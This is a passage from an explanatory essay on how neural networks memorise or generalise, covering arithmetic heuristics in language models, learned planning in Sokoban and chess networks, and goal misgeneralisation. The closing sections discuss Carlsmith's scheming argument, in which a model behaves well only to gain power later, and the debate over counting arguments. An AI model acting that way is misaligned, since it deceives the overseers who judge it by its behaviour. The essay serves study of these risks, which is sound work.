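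Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. No single neuron determines the answer, but 158 ends up with the highest score because many neurons each raise it a little. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind.

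To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers switched them off. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. The model still solved some of the problems that fit the pattern because other heuristics supported the right answer. Removing the neurons expected to matter for a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other patterns.

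The smaller Llama model makes mistakes that an exact algorithm would not. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less total support. This was sometimes because a neuron stayed inactive on a problem that fitted its pattern.

The boundary between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics is not sharp. In the modular addition networks, most hidden units also respond to a simple pattern, a wave of one frequency, and the network outputs the answer with the most combined support. This counts as an algorithm because one formula describes all the units and guarantees the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found no such formula for the language models. They also note that the models they studied treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, while the methods people use need separate digits. Models that process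 one digit at a time might have learned something closer to long addition.

### Does generalisation arrive late in pretraining?

If grokking were typical of language models, we would expect them to memorise arithmetic early in training and learn a better method later. Nikankin and colleagues looked for this change in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from throughout its training. They started with the copy from step 23,000, the earliest they examined that was good at arithmetic, and continued to the end of training at step 143,000.

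The heuristics of the finished model appeared gradually over this period. At each stage, the ones that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so the model was not relying on another method in the meantime.

This is evidence against a late switch, though only for arithmetic in one model. A switch before step 23,000 would have gone unnoticed. The grokking experiments repeated a small dataset thousands of times, whereas pretraining usually goes through most of its text only once or a few times. Pretraining therefore seldom has a long period in which the model has fitted the data and nothing else seems to happen.

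### Combining stored facts

Language models can apply general procedures to the facts they have stored. Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, first activates features for Texas and then uses them to find Austin. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A model that had memorised the whole question with its answer would not have this intermediate step.

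Combining facts in this way saves space. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 cities, a model has to answer five questions about the state that contains it, and each question has 50 possible answers. Storing every answer separately takes about 28,200 bits. Storing each city's state and five facts about each state takes about 7,100 bits.

Claude also shares concepts between languages. The same features for "small" and "opposite" are active whether the question is in English, French or Chinese, and other features turn the result into the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Larger models have more room to store each language separately, so this increase in sharing is good evidence that they also compress.

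A rule gives an answer for every input, but when the model has not stored a fact, such as an unknown person's profession, the right response is "I don't know". In Claude, a circuit that makes the model decline to answer is active by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these features, but the invented name Michael Batkin does not. When researchers activate them artificially, Claude answers that Batkin plays chess. A model can also invent a plausible answer without this intervention if it recognises a name but has stored nothing else about the person.

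### Logic puzzles with one statement changed

Recall is harder to separate from reasoning when researchers can only observe a model's answers. One test is to change a familiar problem slightly and see whether the model still solves it. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that models often give the well-known answer to a famous brainteaser even when a change to the puzzle makes a much simpler answer correct.

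Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, made this systematic with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "We are both knaves" and Bob says "Ann is a knave". A knight could not call herself a knave, so Ann is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob is a knight. If Ann instead says "At least one of us is a knave", she must be a knight and Bob a knave. Changing a few words reverses the answer, but the puzzle requires the same kind of reasoning and is about equally difficult.

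Their memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after such a change:

score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that it still solves when changed)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles at a time, sometimes with only the final answers. On the training puzzles with eight people, the score reached about 0.5, which suggests heavy memorisation. When the researchers redefined knights as liars, the trained models got almost everything wrong.

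Yet the models also became better at puzzles they had not trained on. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. As training continued, the memorisation score rose, but the models could also solve changed versions of a growing share of the training puzzles they had solved. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. The models learned to reason as they memorised, and the same two kinds of learning occur together in the Rules-and-Facts model.

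Llama3-8B improved on new puzzles even when the answer to every training puzzle gave at least one person the wrong role. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct. This is doubtful, because they chose the number of wrong roles at random, from one to everybody. If all numbers were equally likely, more than half of the roles were wrong on average. GPT-4o mini did not improve with the same training, but it did when at most half of the training puzzles had wrong answers.

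Whether a model relies on recall for a given puzzle is also partly predictable. A simple classifier given only the text of the puzzle and its solution had some success at predicting whether GPT-4o mini would still solve the puzzle after a change. For Llama3-8B, the model's internal activity was a better predictor than the text. These 2024 models are much weaker than current ones, so the experiments are better evidence of how training mixes recall with reasoning than of how well language models reason now.

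### One compact algorithm or many small ones

Small networks trained on modular addition learn one compact procedure, and everything else in their weights hardly matters. The language models examined so far instead do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues identified 3,200 neurons that are important for addition in the smaller Llama model. If 100 bits were enough to describe each neuron's pattern, the heuristics would take 320,000 bits. A complete table of additions with sums up to 1,000 would take about five million bits (500,000 entries of 10 bits each), so the heuristics are far shorter than the table, though still far longer than a program for addition.

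Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) offers a hypothesis that might explain how such collections arise. He proposes that a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination would seem arbitrary to anyone who looked only at the finished neuron. Cammarata disputes the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they have more concepts than neurons.

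On this view, a network with more capacity makes finer distinctions. In a small image model, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while a larger model has separate neurons for particular kinds. Rules and exceptions would then be like the larger and smaller branches of a tree, with no sharp line between general knowledge and stored cases.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the evidence is preliminary. In a rough audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of the cases examined had one main job and another 7% had two related ones. The figures depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, a network whose neurons people can understand may still need a long description.

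"One compact algorithm" is therefore a poor description of a large language model as a whole. Text contains millions of facts that no rule can supply, and models can store many of them, at a few bits per parameter. A model compresses by reusing its parts widely. For example, it may use a table of digit sums for dates as well as addition, or one concept of smallness across several languages. It is less certain that procedures for single skills are as fragmented as the arithmetic results suggest. A good test would be to repeat the neuron experiments on a current model that reads numbers one digit at a time.

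## Policies that plan instead of storing moves

A policy assigns an action to each situation an agent can meet. Like a network that adds numbers, an agent can look up its answers in a stored table or compute them when needed. But computing a good move can take much longer than adding two numbers, so running time matters here as well as description length.

### A grid with walls

Suppose an agent has to find its way across a 20 by 20 grid in which some squares are walls. There are 400 × 400 = 160,000 pairs of position and goal. Storing one of four possible moves takes two bits, so a table with the best move for every pair takes about 320,000 bits. If a wall moves, many entries become wrong and need to be recomputed.

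A search procedure can work out the same moves from a map, which takes one bit per square, or 400 bits. The procedure labels the goal 0, the open squares next to it 1, the unlabelled open squares next to those 2, and so on until the labels reach the agent. The agent then steps to a square whose label is one lower than its own. A program for this takes about 300 characters, or 2,400 bits. The program and map together are less than 1% as long as the table, and the same program works on any new map.

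However, the table needs one look-up per move, while the search may have to check the four neighbours of all 400 squares. An agent with a memory can keep the labels until the goal or the walls change, so that each later move needs at most four checks. A neural network can label many squares at once, but a goal 30 moves away still takes 30 steps in sequence, or 15 if the search starts from both ends, so a network with too few layers cannot finish the search.

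A route of 40 moves takes 80 bits to store, so the search program is shorter than a list of routes only when the list has more than 30 of them. A rule of thumb such as "step towards the goal, and follow any wall in the way" is shorter and faster than search, but fails on some maps.

### Seen and unseen game levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers often used to test agents on the same game levels used in training, so they couldn't tell whether an agent had stored moves or learned a general skill. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to tell the two apart. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates as many different levels as the experimenters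 want.

The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer convolutional network and a deeper one, each trained on different numbers of levels for the same number of steps.

| Training levels | Three layers: seen | Three layers: unseen | Deeper: seen | Deeper: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
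| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

A pure table of moves would be useless on a new level. Even the agents trained on 100 levels solved two thirds of the new ones, so they must have learned something general, presumably to run right and jump over common obstacles. But they also relied on details of the levels they knew, and agents had to train on thousands of levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

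Agents needed even more variety to learn mazes. In a second game, the agent had to find the goal in a random maze of up to 25 by 25 squares while seeing only the 9 by 9 patch around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap closed only when they trained on about 128,000 mazes. Counting bits, as in the grid example, therefore badly underestimates how much variety an agent needs. The agent also has to learn to recognise walls, explore and remember where it has been, from a reward that comes only when it reaches the goal.

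Other changes to training narrowed the gap without adding levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, weight decay and dropout helped, and making some of the agent's actions random helped more, perhaps because a random action takes the agent off any memorised sequence of moves.

The same pattern appeared across the 16 games of Procgen, a benchmark that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also improved scores on the training levels. This makes sense if the agents had begun to learn skills that carry over between training levels.

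In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order, sending them back to the first level whenever they failed. The agents became competent on the first several levels of most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Policies that use few bits

Instead of adding levels, one can penalise complexity directly. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charged agents for the information they take from their observations. At each step, the agent turns what it observes into an internal code z and also predicts that code from the previous one and its last action. The cost is

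log₂(probability of z given the observation) − log₂(predicted probability of z)

When an observation makes a certain code inevitable, the agent uses one bit if it had given that code a probability of one half, and ten bits if it had given it a probability of 1/1,024. An agent can therefore use fewer bits by predicting better, or by staying in situations that are easy to predict. In a driving simulation, agents with a tight limit on bits overtook fewer cars and stayed farther from the car in front.

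A simulated walking robot limited to 0.3 bits per observation scored 3,562, compared with 1,978 using the best earlier type of method under the same limit. Compressed policies also performed better with missing observations, heavier bodies and slippery ground. They often received less reward on the training task, which Eysenbach and colleagues consider unavoidable.

This penalty differs from description length. In the grid example, an agent that replays a stored route takes no bits from its observations, however long the route is, while the search procedure has to read the 400-bit map. On a single level, the penalty could therefore favour memorising. It favours a general policy only if the levels vary enough that an agent fails when it ignores its observations.

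*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) builds the preference for simplicity into the network's architecture. The network standardises its inputs and combines residual connections with layer normalisation. With random weights, it computes lower-frequency functions than a plain network. Enlarging a plain network from 100,000 to 17 million weights made agents worse at controlling simulated humanoids, while enlarging SimBa made them better.

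Among the variants Lee and colleagues tested, networks that computed simpler functions with random weights generally earned more reward after training. On difficult humanoid and dog tasks, adding residual connections alone raised a plain network's average score by 50 points, layer normalisation alone by 150, and the full design by 550. Simplicity may not be the cause, because normalisation also makes training more stable. The agents were tested on the same tasks they trained on, so the experiments show that they learned better, but not whether they would perform better on new levels.

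### From compression to learned search

In the grid example, a programmer wrote the search procedure. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training could produce one without anyone writing it. They use the term mesa-optimiser for a network that internally searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network.

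The argument starts with tasks that need a complex policy. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a network can avoid storing a complex policy by storing a way to find good actions instead. For example, a general search algorithm may take fewer bits to store than a list of every turn in a long, complicated maze. Training on that one maze might then produce a network that can solve all mazes.

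For a single maze, at two bits per move, a 2,400-bit search program is shorter than a stored route only if the route has more than 1,200 moves. No route in a 20 by 20 grid needs more than 399, so the maze would have to be much larger. The argument for planning is much stronger when the tasks vary.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of variety with a simple model. Training has a fixed amount of optimisation, P, to spend. It can tune the network's moves for each of N environments separately, or build a search procedure that supplies an amount x in whichever environment the network meets. If building the procedure costs f(x), each environment receives

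(P − f(x))/N + x

They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². The best choices are then:

| Environments | Tuning per environment | Search | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499.5 | 1 | 500.5 | 500 |
| 20 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing with two environments, but with 100, each gets so little tuning that relying entirely on search works best. In the model, however, every environment needs a completely different policy, so no rule of thumb can work in most of them. The CoinRun agents evidently learned such rules from only 100 levels.

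The argument also assumes that training can find a search algorithm. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never find one that is useless until most of its parts are in place. A limit on the network's size adds pressure to compress, but the network must still be large enough to contain the search. The network also needs enough computation at run time, and a memory helps because it lets the search continue over several moves. A penalty on running time makes search less likely, because it favours policies whose answers were worked out during training.

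### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a good test because it meets most of these conditions. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network for such games that applies three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. It learns from rewards alone, without a built-in search or a model of the game.

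Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million weights on 900,000 Sokoban levels. Storing a 50-move solution for every level, at two bits per move, would take 90 million bits. The weights contain only 41 million bits, even counting all 32 bits of each, so they could not hold a table of these solutions.

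In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. A linear classifier could predict from the network's activity whether a box would later leave a given square, and in which direction. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

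A classifier can also pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. They designed levels with a short and a long route and changed the network's activity to represent the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra waiting time.

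The network sometimes creates this extra time on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it often walks in circles before a push it cannot undo, and that its plan changes 60% faster during these loops. They could read its plan for the boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they found no sign that it compares several complete plans and picks the one with the highest value, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in that sense.

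A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced the procedure to the weights. It reports that particular units represent "a box on this square will move right", and other units represent moves in the other directions. Small sets of weights, the same for every square, extend a path by one square at a time. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a path and erases it, so another path can take over. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

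This procedure resembles the search in the grid example, but run from both ends, and it can work beyond the training levels. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 levels, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. Whether it meets the original definition depends on how explicitly a network has to represent its objective. This one compares pieces of paths by the strength of their activity instead of calculating a score for each plan, but it has clearly learned a general planning procedure. The architecture made that easier by providing memory, repeated steps and the same weights for every square. The Sokoban results therefore show that training can find a planning procedure in favourable conditions, but not how much pressure for compression contributed. Bush and colleagues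 also report evidence of planning in a more conventional image network, which suggests this special design is not essential.

### Chess with and without search

Chess programs usually combine a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network playing chess well without that explicit search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess program, would rate each move. The transformer played the move with the best predicted rating, without an explicit search, and reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

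The network could not have stored its training data. The 15.3 billion ratings, at 7 bits each, come to about 107 billion bits, while the weights have fewer than 9 billion. The network solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, though only 1.33% of those puzzles started from a position in the training data.

Explicit search still improves play. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the network of Leela Chess Zero, another leading program, had a rating of 2,292 when it chose moves directly and 2,858 when it guided a search with 400 simulations per move. The 566-point difference means the searching version would score about 96% against the other. The network contains a great deal of knowledge that required search to produce, but more computation at run time makes it play better.

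*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's network looks ahead internally, using 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. The network keeps separate activity for each square of the board. Disturbing the activity on the destination square of the player's second move greatly reduced the probability of the correct first move. A classifier could also read that second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

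These results show that the network represents the best line, but not that it compares alternative lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

Looking ahead does not always determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network had the right move in a middle layer but a worse one at the end. Most of these puzzles needed a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. The look-ahead still worked normally. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safe positions, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

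So Leela's network combines look-ahead with rules of thumb, and the rules of thumb sometimes override the look-ahead. This result is more mixed than the argument from compression would suggest. One reason may be that the network is trained to predict the results of a search that another program has already run. Another may be that it has only 15 layers in which to choose a move.

Language models can get round such a limit by writing out their reasoning before they answer. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* reconstructed the moves that language models considered in their written reasoning while playing four-in-a-row.

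According to this 2026 study, the models searched less deeply than people do. Searching deeper did not improve their play once the researchers controlled for how many alternatives the models considered. Extra running time therefore doesn't guarantee a deeper search.

### Goals that fit the same training levels

An agent that plans well can still pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the training equally well. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent with the second goal will navigate competently to the wrong place. This is the shortcut problem from image classification, except that the agent can use all its navigation skill to pursue the wrong goal.

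CoinRun has the same ambiguity because the coin is always at the far right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by moving the coin after training. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made this much less common.

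"Run to the right" is plausibly simpler than "find the coin", because the agent does not have to recognise a coin. That fits simplicity bias, but the experiment did not measure the complexity of either goal. The agent may have only a habit of moving right, without representing any goal.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training more capable systems could produce a model that behaves well only because this helps it gain power later for some other goal. One argument that it could is that almost any long-term goal would give a model this motive, so simplicity bias can select the simplest of them. A model whose final goal is what training rewards must have that particular goal, which may be more complex.

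Carlsmith gave this argument little weight, partly because the saving in bits may be tiny. A capable model already has concepts for most possible goals, so specifying a goal only requires pointing to one of them, which takes about 20 bits if there are a million. But if the prior halves with every extra bit, a goal that is 20 bits shorter is a million times as likely, so even a small saving could matter. Nobody has shown that training follows such a prior. A scheming model also needs extra computation to determine when to act as if it were aligned, so a preference for fast solutions would count against scheming.

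In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to the related argument that scheming is likely because far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. They replied that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, since the functions that fit the training data but fail on new data vastly outnumber those that succeed on both. They also doubted that networks have a separate place where training could put one goal or another.

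Evan Hubinger answered that one should count programs or settings of the weights, not behaviours. Simple functions then count for more, and the count correctly predicts generalisation. This reply defends the counting method but doesn't establish the conclusion, because the number of possible bad goals is no longer enough to support it. The conclusion now depends on which kind of model has the larger share of weight settings and whether gradient descent reaches it, and neither side has measured that.

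For the small Sokoban network, researchers can compare the learned objective with the reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, so a shorter path earned a higher reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity representing a path does not reflect its length. The network usually picks short paths anyway, because they connect a box to its target sooner and then suppress competing paths. By exploiting this, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two paths.
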